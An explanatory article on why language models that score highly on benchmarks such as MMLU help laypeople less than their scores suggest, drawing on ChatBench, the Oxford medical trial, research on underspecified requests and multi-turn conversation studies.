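# Why models that know the answer still fail when laypeople supply the inputs

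## From a written test question to a person with a problem

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let anyone describe a problem to a model and get an answer. The leading models now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, but experts write those exam questions and include the facts needed to answer them. A layperson (someone without training in the relevant field) has to describe the problem without that help and then decide what to do with the reply. A model that answers an exam question correctly can therefore be of little use to a person who has the problem the question describes.

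The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Some of that gap comes from the tests themselves, which may be out of date or contain questions that leaked into the training data. Another part arises when people interact with the model, and it would remain even if those problems were fixed.

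### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the most widely used, MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for graduate schools.

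In the original procedure, the tester gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then a new question with four options. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the tester takes the most probable letter as its answer. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Random guessing yields 25%, and the leading models score over 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

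One of the law questions concerns Seller, an encyclopedia salesman who drives up to a house past a sign with the words "No salesmen" and a warning to proceed at one's own risk. An explosive charge buried in the driveway goes off and injures him. The model has to choose whether he can recover damages from the owner, Hermit, and the options involve such things as the warning sign, whether Hermit meant only to deter intruders, and whether he reasonably feared them. The question contains the facts a law student needs and very little else. A real salesman might ask only whether he can claim for an injury on a customer's drive. He might leave out the sign because it embarrasses him, or because he never read it. He might not know that the explosion came from a buried charge rather than a gas pipe.

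Many benchmark questions were first written as exam questions for people, and their facts are tidy because exam writers follow rules. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) sets out such rules in an item-writing guide, which UCNS, a US body that certifies neurological subspecialists, hosts on its website. Much of the guide covers vignettes, which are short written cases used to test people or models. A vignette has to include all the relevant facts in a fixed order: age and gender, place of care, symptoms and their duration, history, examination findings, and test results. A knowledgeable candidate should be able to answer without seeing the options. This last rule in effect guarantees that the vignette contains enough information to answer the question, which a message from a member of the public may not.

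In an example from the NBME guide, a 47-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with shortness of breath and pain in her left leg when she walks. She returned from Europe the day before on a ten-hour flight, she takes an oral contraceptive, and her left calf is more than two centimetres bigger around than her right. The question writer, who already knew the diagnosis, chose these details because they point to a blood clot in a vein. A woman with the same clot, at home with her phone, might mention the breathlessness but not the flight, and she has probably not measured her calves.

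Question writers also leave information out. The NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells writers in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2022) to exclude irrelevant information that may mislead the candidate. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) similarly limits questions to the information necessary for answering them. The NBME is less strict and allows some incidental findings, since sorting the important from the unimportant is part of a clinician's skill. But it cautions writers against following real cases too closely, because real patients often have red herrings. It also asks that patients in vignettes tell the truth, or else that the writer supply the clinician's interpretation of their story. An examination question may therefore contain some irrelevant details, but an expert has checked them.

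None of this is a fault in an examination, which is meant to test whether the candidate knows medicine or law. A question with a missing fact would test something else. The problem arises when readers use the score to predict how a model will perform with the public. Statisticians already warn about a similar inference. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the larger population of similar questions. A model's results on the two can differ. But even generalized accuracy only covers questions like those in the benchmark. If those are complete and well edited, so is the population they represent, and it doesn't include hurried messages from people with half the facts.

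### Three accuracies and the outcome gap

To see what changes when a person comes between the question and the model, researchers need results on the same questions under different conditions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, collected three kinds of result for each question, which they called AI-alone, user-alone and user-AI. The corresponding terms used from here on are these:

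- Model-alone accuracy is how often a model is right when a tester gives it the full written question.
- User-alone accuracy is how often people are right on the same questions without the model.
- User-with-model accuracy is how often people are right after talking to the model in their own words.

The outcome gap is the first of these minus the last:

outcome gap = model-alone accuracy − user-with-model accuracy

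Suppose, using invented figures, that a model alone answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, people alone answer 45, and people with the model answer 52. The outcome gap is 90 minus 52, or 38 percentage points. The benefit of having the model is user-with-model accuracy minus user-alone accuracy, which here is 7 points. If people alone had answered only 10 questions correctly, the outcome gap would still be 38 points, but the benefit would be 42. The outcome gap can also be negative, since a person who catches the model's mistakes may do better than the model alone.

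The subtraction is meaningful only if both conditions use the same questions and marking. Measuring the benefit also requires comparing similar people with and without the model, or the same people before and after using it.

Chang and colleagues list some ways real conversations differ from a benchmark that gives the model the whole question at once. Two users with the same aim may word their requests differently. Users may also leave information out of their first message, or write later messages that make sense only given the earlier ones.

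### Five steps from a problem to a decision

A bicycle repair shows where the facts can go missing. As a test question, it might read: "A cyclist has fitted a new chain to a bicycle with several years of use. The gear cable is correctly adjusted and nothing is bent. When she pedals hard, the chain jumps, but only on the two rear sprockets she uses most. Which part should she replace?" The answer is the cassette, the set of sprockets on the rear wheel, because the old chain and sprockets wore down together and a new chain no longer fits the worn teeth. A model with a fair knowledge of bicycles should find this easy.

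The cyclist starts with a bicycle that makes an alarming noise on hills, not with the test question. Five things have to happen before she buys the right part.

1. She notices the facts that matter. She has certainly noticed the jumping, but perhaps not that it happens only under hard pedalling, or only on two sprockets.
2. She describes some of what she has noticed. She might write, "My gears keep slipping, how do I adjust them?" The new chain does not come up, because to her it is the one part that cannot be at fault.
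3. The model may ask for more. A clarifying question is one the model asks to obtain missing information or settle a doubtful meaning, and in this case "Have you replaced any parts recently?" would do.
4. The model answers. With the new chain in view it can name the cassette. Without it, the natural reply to her message is a set of instructions for adjusting the cable.
5. She decides what to do. If the reply lists four possible causes, she may try the cheapest one, or stop at the first.

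Her message is an underspecified request, meaning it leaves out facts or aims needed for a correct answer. She also guessed at the cause, asking how to adjust the gears rather than why they slip.

Some arithmetic shows how modest losses add up. Suppose that 80% of cyclists in this position notice the important facts, and 80% of those mention them. Suppose that the model, once it has the facts, answers correctly 90% of the time, and that 90% of the people who get a correct answer act on it. Suppose also that the model asks no questions, so that the third step drops out. The share of cyclists who get through all the remaining steps is

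0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52

These numbers are invented and are not estimates, but they show how a process can use a model that is right nine times in ten and still work about half the time. If nobody reaches the right decision some other way, the outcome gap is 38 points.

The same invented numbers illustrate how much different improvements would help. A model that never made a mistake with the full facts would raise the result only from 0.52 to about 0.58, and the outcome gap would grow to 42 points because model-alone accuracy would have risen faster than the result for people. If the original model instead asks one good question that recovers the facts from half of the cyclists who had noticed them but not mentioned them, the second factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the result is again about 0.58. If the question also sends half of the unobservant cyclists back to look at the bicycle,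 the first factor rises to 0.9 as well, and the result reaches about 0.66.

The multiplication above is valid because each rate refers only to the people who got through the steps before it. A researcher who measured the rates separately, in different groups of people, could not multiply them, because real steps are not independent. Someone who knows bicycles is more likely to notice the pattern, mention the new chain and understand the reply, so the failures tend to fall on the same people. In the extreme case, where the 20% who fail to notice are exactly the 20% who would fail to describe, 20% of cyclists fail in the first two steps instead of 36%, and the final figure is about 0.65.

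A failed step does not always ruin the outcome. The model may mention worn sprockets anyway because they are a common cause of slipping, or the cyclist may lose patience and take the bicycle to a shop. A conversation can also repeat the steps, as when a puzzling answer prompts the person to look again. Researchers therefore have to measure user-with-model accuracy by observing people, because they cannot calculate it from a benchmark score and a few plausible rates.

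### Post-training, reward and simulated users

Whether a model asks anything at the third step depends partly on how its developer trained it. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people, for instance whether it replies at once or asks a question first. This stage often includes examples of good replies for the model to imitate.

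Training often includes reward as well. A reward is a score given to a model's output, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from people's preferences between replies or, in subjects such as mathematics, from an automatic check of the answer. Nothing in this process ensures that the reply that would have helped the person most gets a high score.

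Training and testing a model in conversation takes many exchanges, and human participants are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the task as a probability, P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where uₜ is the person's next message, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, and Ψ is the information the simulator has about the person, such as age, knowledge of the subject or circumstances. For the cyclist, Ψ might include the new chain and an instruction not to mention it unless the model asks. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), most researchers build their simulators by telling an ordinary assistant model to act as a user, so a model trained to give clear and helpful answers has to play someone who may be vague, mistaken or in a hurry.

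## The same questions put to models, to people, and to people using models

Chang and colleagues measured all three accuracies on 396 questions from MMLU. Of these, 228 cover elementary to college mathematics, 84 cover conceptual physics, and 84 ask for moral judgements about short scenarios. They used only questions that had passed an earlier error check. They also had OpenAI's o1 model answer the questions and reviewed by hand the ones it got wrong, because a faulty answer key would mark correct answers wrong.

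### How the study worked

For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and registered their analyses in advance. They randomly assigned each participant questions from one subject and one of two models from 2024. The strong model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the weak one was Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned $5 plus ten cents per correct answer.

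In the answer-first condition, people tried each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot. In the direct-to-AI condition, they could use it immediately. The answer-first condition let the researchers compare how the same person did on the same question before and after getting help. But trying a question first might change how someone uses the chatbot, and people outside a study probably go straight to it, so the researchers included both conditions.

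They also measured model-alone accuracy in more than one way, asking each model each question 50 times. The letter-only method, common on public leaderboards, requires the model to reply with a single letter. In the free-text method, the model receives only the question and options and can reply in any form. GPT-4o then extracts the final answer.

Letter-only scores differed from user-with-model accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. They were lower than user-with-model accuracy in eight of the ten combinations of model and subject, probably because a model that answers with a single letter has no room to work out a calculation. On elementary mathematics, GPT-4o scored 74% this way, while people using it scored 92%. Free-text scores differed from user-with-model accuracy by 10 points on average. The table uses free-text scores for model-alone accuracy and the direct-to-AI condition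 for user-with-model accuracy.

| Model and subject | User-alone (%) | User-with-model (%) | Model-alone (%) | Outcome gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 78 | 92 | 99 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 41 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 28 | 52 | 73 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 | −7 |
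| Llama-3.1-8b, elementary mathematics | 81 | 86 | 88 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, high school mathematics | 45 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, college mathematics | 40 | 46 | 41 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, conceptual physics | 46 | 67 | 62 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, moral scenarios | 79 | 72 | 49 | −23 |

GPT-4o has a statistically significant outcome gap in mathematics and physics, though the college figures rest on only 38 questions. Its users still gained a lot, with physics accuracy rising from 55% to 84%. For Llama, the only significant difference is in moral scenarios, where people using it scored 23 points higher than the model alone. People without the model scored 79% on those questions, slightly better than people with it, although that difference could be due to chance.

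With the five subjects weighted equally, the outcome gap is about 10 points for GPT-4o and about −6 for Llama. The two models scored 25 points apart on the benchmark without users, but with users they were only 9 points apart in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. An organisation choosing a chatbot for the public could easily overpay for the stronger model if it looked only at model-alone scores.

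Averages also hide how poorly the benchmark predicts which questions people will struggle with. Across questions, the correlation between model-alone and user-with-model accuracy was about 0.45, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the scatter is noise, because only a few people answered each question with each model, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.9. Adding user-alone accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 in the answer-first condition and 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition.

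### When the model knows the answer and the user gets it wrong

GPT-4o, working alone, answered some of the study's questions correctly in all 50 attempts. People using GPT-4o still chose the wrong option in more than 300 conversations about these questions. The model had given the correct answer in 36% of those conversations. In the rest, it gave either no clear answer (43%) or a wrong one (21%), so the person never had a correct answer to accept or reject. There were 116 such conversations with Llama, which had given the correct answer in only 23% of them.

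These people could see the full question throughout, with the relevant facts already picked out, but in 69% of the GPT-4o failures the person's first real message was not a close rephrasing of it. People commonly asked a related but different question, often leaving out a fact that the calculation needed.

One question in the study shows how omitting a single detail can lead a user to the wrong answer. A bag holds 4 red and 6 blue marbles, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. The probability that both are the same colour is 7/15, or about 0.47. If a user doesn't mention that the first marble isn't put back, and the model assumes that it is, the model will calculate 0.52, which is correct for the question it received. The user may well then choose the nearby option of 8/15, or about 0.53, because 0.52 isn't listed.

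Replies labelled "no clear answer" can still be correct and useful. Another question asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could not round to 500 when rounding to the nearest hundred. Someone who types the question without the options might learn that whole numbers from 450 to 549 round to 500, but they still have to apply that rule. If they then choose 547, the mistake is at least partly theirs. GPT-4o also labelled the transcripts, so the percentages include any errors it made.

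The interface may have encouraged short messages. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so people had to retype or paraphrase the question, and a ten-cent reward gave them little reason to type out a long one. The researchers reasoned that a person with a real problem has it in their head and has nothing to paste. They also point out that the free-text score already shows what would happen if everyone pasted the question. People with problems of their own may write more carefully than paid participants, but they lack a complete written version to work from. It is unclear which effect is larger.

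Only 34% of all conversations in the study followed the sequence assumed in a benchmark, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

### What the model added, and what people added

In the answer-first condition, people using a model corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong alone and changed 10% of those they had got right to wrong ones. In pilot studies, 63 of 66 corrections matched the model's answer, so the improvement did not come simply from thinking about the question twice.

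Whether this exchange helps depends on how often the person is right alone. If someone gets 60 of 100 questions right alone, these rates would spoil 6 correct answers and fix about 22 wrong ones, for a total of about 76. If u is the share of questions the person gets right alone, the help raises their score when 0.54 × (1 − u) > 0.10 × u, which means u is below about 0.84. Above that level the same rates would lower it, but the rates would probably change, since a person who knows the subject that well should be harder to mislead.

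On some questions, people using a model were more accurate than the model alone. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%. With Llama, they were more accurate on 44% and less accurate on 39%, partly because Llama made more mistakes for people to catch.

The researchers looked separately at questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that a user answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations the model had given the right answer, so the user's wording may have helped it. In about 10% the model started with a wrong answer, or none, and reached the right one later. Because the researchers chose only conversations where the user answered correctly, these cases show that users can get a better answer out of a model, but not how often they do. Some of the remaining successes must be luck, since a guess among four options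 is right a quarter of the time.

### Losses before and after the answer

The transcripts make it possible to divide an outcome gap in two. Let M be model-alone accuracy and U user-with-model accuracy, and let C be the share of conversations in which the model gives the person the correct answer. Then

M − U = (M − C) + (C − U)

The term M − C is the loss before the answer, which includes anything that makes the model less accurate in conversation than on the written question, such as a missing fact or a misread message. The term C − U is the loss after the answer. It counts people who received the correct answer from the model but did not use it, minus people who got the question right without it.

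Suppose, with invented figures, that a model alone answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but gives the correct answer in only 65 of 100 conversations with users. Of those 65 users, 58 use the answer and 7 do not. Of the other 35, 5 reach the right answer anyway. User-with-model accuracy is therefore 63%, and the outcome gap is 27 points. Of that gap, 25 points arise because the model gives fewer correct answers in conversation, and the other 2 are the net effect of what users do with its answers. A campaign to make people trust the model could help at most the 7 who ignored a correct answer, and it might well lead some of the 5 who rightly ignored a bad answer to accept it.

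On the questions that GPT-4o always got right alone, M is 100%, so every wrong final answer adds to the gap. At least 64% of the gap on these questions therefore arose before the model answered. The true share is higher if anyone got such a question right without the model's help, because each such person increases the loss before the model's answer and reduces the loss after it by the same amount.

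Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reanalysed the answer-first data from ChatBench, keeping only the cases in which the model had given a definite answer. This left 2,199 pairs of answers, given before and after using the chatbot, by 315 people. Their accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with a model. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4% and people using it scored 85.1%, a gap of 3.3 points. In the full answer-first data, the gap for GPT-4o is about 10 points, averaged over the five subjects. The two figures weight the questions differently, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the gap is much smaller once the model has given a definite answer.

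People switched to GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time when it differed from their own. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule selected GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

With Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real people. The rule used only two numbers, while the people could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. Trusting the model more would have helped GPT-4o's users a little and might have harmed Llama's.

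The reanalysis also explains when two sources are better than one by treating a person's decision as a weighted sum, w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A. Here ℓ_H and ℓ_A measure how strongly the human's and the model's evidence favour an answer, and the weights measure how much the person relies on each. On this account, people gave the model's evidence only a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. The ideal weight also depends on how much the two sources overlap. A model that repeats what the person already knows adds nothing, and treating the repetition as new evidence may leave the person worse off than before. In these data, the overlap was greatest in mathematics and close to zero in moral scenarios, and it was greater for Llama than for GPT-4o.

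### Newer models and other tasks

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are old by the field's standards, and better models might have closed the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The 57 participants were biology novices who could consult several models and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17%.

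Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Of the novices with models, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, so they were not simply careless. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they suggest that relying on the models too little may explain part of the shortfall.

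The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This result needs some caution because a few participants recognised questions that were available in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. The novices also had far more time and more sources than a model answering in a single attempt.

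People using a chatbot outscored the chatbot alone more convincingly in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 112 people answered nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages, using the manual itself and a chatbot that searched it for relevant passages before answering. The researchers tested three sizes of Llama model, and with each, people scored higher than the chatbot did when it received the original question once. Results were similar with the middle-sized and largest models, with no statistically significant difference between them, much as the difference between models shrank in ChatBench.

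Several features of the task favoured the users. They could start from the same wording as the benchmark by pasting in the question, which was their most common first move. If the reply was poor, they split the question into parts or found the right passage in the manual and gave it to the chatbot. They could therefore supply facts that the model's search had missed. People in ChatBench had no way to look up such facts.

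Participants did worst on a question about how long it takes to turn a plane around in the air at the standard rate. Because of the question's wording, the chatbot often gave the time for a full circle of 360 degrees, although turning around takes only 180. Many participants did not notice the mistake, although the reply they read explicitly mentioned 360 degrees.

A much larger body of evidence suggests that the ChatBench pattern for GPT-4o is typical. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.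 This is a stricter standard than the outcome gap, which always compares people using the model with the model alone, even when people alone outperform the model.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks ranged from decisions to creative work, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. People gained most from AI when the AI alone was better than they were. This was mainly the case in decision tasks, which resemble a layperson asking for an answer more than creative tasks do. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of their agents' work, but their earlier review, done by hand on a largely separate set of studies, found the same pattern.

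Averages also hide successes on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers nine sets of questions on which AI beat people by 19 points on average. On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people with the best form of assistance scored 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann, who found that skill at working with a model is distinct from skill at answering alone. Some of their users made progress on problems that neither the user nor the model could solve separately. Two people with the same user-alone accuracy may therefore have different outcome gaps.

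### The Oxford medical trial

Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. The researchers then had 1,298 people in Britain use either one of the models or their usual resources, such as an internet search. People with a model identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for identifying conditions. The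 Oxford team studied about 30 conversations in detail and found that people often gave incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect replies. In the brain haemorrhage scenario, one person described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room.

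Models alone outperformed people using models by more than 60 percentage points at naming the condition, but by only about 12 at choosing what to do. The smaller gap is not reassuring, because the models alone chose the right action little more than half the time, so even people who matched them would have made the wrong decision in more than four cases out of ten.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the fall in diagnostic accuracy largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from laypeople. They may be right, but the two headline figures are not enough to establish this. The 34.5% is based on people's final conclusions, so it reflects symptoms people left out, good descriptions the model misjudged, and correct suggestions people passed over. Splitting the gap would require C, the share of conversations in which the model named the right condition.

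Even with a transcript, deciding what caused a failure can require judgement. The person with the "terrible" headache left out that it was worse than any before, which is a warning sign. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs too, and a doctor who heard about them would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it began. Information can therefore be lost before the answer in at least two ways, through the user's omission and through the model's failure to ask. *Hx2Dx* (2026), a test in which models conduct the medical interview themselves, is designed to separate findings that the model never obtained from findings that it obtained but misinterpreted.

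An experiment can also isolate the loss that occurs before the answer by changing only how the model gathers information. Breda and colleagues did this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who wanted to discuss their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among the 517 cases that clinicians assessed, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A list counted as correct if its five diagnoses included the one the person had received from a healthcare provider. The experiment measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list (C), not what people went on to believe or do.

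## When the description leaves out what matters

The Fitbit users got more accurate diagnoses from a chatbot that interviewed them, which suggests that their own accounts left something out. To study such omissions, researchers need a way to tell an incomplete request from one that is merely short.

### What makes a request underspecified

A request is underspecified when the best answer differs among the situations that fit what the person has written. Even a five-word request is complete if the same answer is best in every situation that fits it. In symbols, let S(d) be the set of situations that fit a description d, and let a(s) be the best answer in situation s. The description is underspecified when S(d) contains two situations s and t for which a(s) ≠ a(t).

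*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a school arithmetic problem that illustrates the difference between omitting a detail that matters and omitting one that doesn't. Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. If he leaves out the melting, the answer appears to be three hours, but he can leave out his sister without changing it.

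Taken literally, the definition would make almost every request underspecified, because some far-fetched situation, such as someone stealing the snowballs, would always change the answer. In practice, S(d) has to contain only situations likely enough to matter, and deciding which ones those are takes judgement. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a test in which users reveal the details of a task one message at a time. A request counts as underspecified until the user has supplied a predefined set of details sufficient to answer it. Eight people checked the conversations and found that some of these sets included details that only confirmed a default assumption, so the researchers had to remove those details.

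An ambiguous request is different because its words can be read in more than one way. Someone who asks how to get rid of a mole may mean the animal or the mark on the skin. A badly worded request contains all the necessary facts, but in clumsy or mistaken language. If Jay types "snowballs 20 hour, lose 2 evry 15 min, want 60, how long", a reader can still work out that he needs five hours.

A single message can have all of these faults, but a missing fact is the hardest to detect. A model can consider both meanings of "mole" because the word is in the message. If the melting rate is missing, nothing in the message indicates that, so a model can notice the omission only if it knows what this kind of problem depends on.

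A description may leave out a detail, as in the snowball problem, or the person's aim. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, mentions a person who asked a librarian to check whether a certain place existed. The inquiry turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Another person's request for an address in a directory led to a search on moulds. A librarian could have answered either question correctly as asked without helping the person. Benchmarks rarely reveal this kind of failure, because the question writer has already decided what the person wants to know.

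### Why people leave things out

Taylor, a library director, recorded interviews with librarians at specialist libraries about how they worked out what people wanted. He distinguished four levels of need. The first is the visceral need, a vague dissatisfaction that a person may not be able to put into words. The second is the conscious need, a rambling mental description of the problem, and the third is the formalized need, a clear statement of it. The last is the compromised need, in which the person recasts the question to suit what they think the library can provide.

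The cyclist with the slipping gears may have gone through the same process. She started with an alarming noise and ended up asking how to adjust her gears, perhaps because she knew that instructions for that exist. In Taylor's account, a skilled librarian works back from the compromised question to the need behind it.

The librarians tried to learn five things: the subject, the person's purpose, their background, how the question fitted the library's files, and what kind of answer they would accept. Taylor thought the purpose was probably the most critical, since people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. But asking about purpose may fail when someone has come on another person's behalf. One librarian said that researchers sent by a vice president did not always know the reason for the request.

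Another librarian said that putting a question in writing did not help either, because writing provides no feedback. Taylor's paper records how experienced librarians understood their work. It has no figures on how often people leave out their aim, and Taylor noted that no quantitative data on these conversations existed.

People who do not know a field cannot tell which facts an expert would need. They may also leave out a fact whose importance they understand, because they assume the listener already knows it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, studied a closely related error, in which people who know something overestimate how much of it others know. They expressed it as a formula:

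E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) E(X | I₀)

X is a quantity people are trying to forecast. I₀ is what a less-informed person knows, and I₁ is that plus some extra information. E(X | I₀) is the best forecast from I₀ alone. The left-hand side is the better-informed person's estimate of the less-informed person's forecast. If w is 0, the better-informed person sets the extra information aside completely, and if w is 1, they act as though everybody has it. Suppose uninformed people forecast 100 on average and the true figure is 140. If w is 0.5, someone who knows the true figure would guess that the others had forecast 120.

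In the experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings for 1980. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and estimated what the first group had predicted. They earned money for accurate estimates but still guessed too close to the actual earnings. Telling people the right answer after each estimate made no measurable difference, although only 13 people received this feedback. When participants traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the bias fell by about half.

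One company's report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced its 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and should matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Camerer and colleagues suggest that a reader who knew about the rise would find the remark more revealing than it was. An expert who knows that a new chain can slip on worn sprockets may likewise expect any cyclist to mention the new chain.

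The experiment involved forecasts rather than conversations, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. But the person asking is also the better-informed party about their own circumstances. Someone with a leaking tap can see what kind it is and may forget that the chatbot cannot. If feedback fails here too, a general reminder to "include all relevant details" is unlikely to help much, because the person does not realize the detail is missing.

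### When the facts arrive one at a time

Laban and colleagues tested how models perform when they receive an incomplete request and get the remaining facts later. They split about 600 complete instructions into pieces called shards. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. In one arithmetic problem, the first shard asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The other four mention his sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60, and the melting.

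GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the shards and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about melting would normally be told about it. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the shards ran out. The model could therefore make several attempts and get credit for the best one, which it could not do when it received the complete instruction.

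Splitting an instruction might damage it, so the researchers also gave each model all the shards at once as a bulleted list. Models performed 95.1% as well on these lists as on the original instructions. When the same shards arrived one at a time, performance fell by 39% relative to the originals, averaged over the tasks and 15 models, and every model did worse on every task.

The researchers also tried repeating the facts with two of the models. The table shows average scores on the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

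| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All shards at once | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One shard per message, earlier shards repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One shard per message, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the user's final message contains everything the model needs, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than when it gets the same list with no prior conversation. The earlier exchange must have caused the drop. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, attempt a full answer too soon, and then rely on that attempt after new facts have contradicted it. Models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, did no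 better than the others.

Because a model's replies vary from one run to the next, the researchers ran every conversation ten times and calculated two further measures from the scores. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, roughly the model's score on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the distance between a good run and a bad one:

A = P₉₀(scores), U = P₉₀(scores) − P₁₀(scores)

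On average, giving models the shards one at a time reduced their aptitude by 16% and increased their unreliability by 112%. GPT-4o's score fell from 80 to 66 on a good run and from 59 to 18 on a bad run. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models became much less reliable rather than much less able.

The measures are biased toward that conclusion on right-or-wrong tasks, where every run scores 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in only two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 by the usual method of calculating percentiles, the same as a model that solves it every time. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore be counted entirely as unreliability. The distinction between lost aptitude and unreliability matters little to someone seeking help, who has only one conversation and often cannot tell a good run from a bad one.

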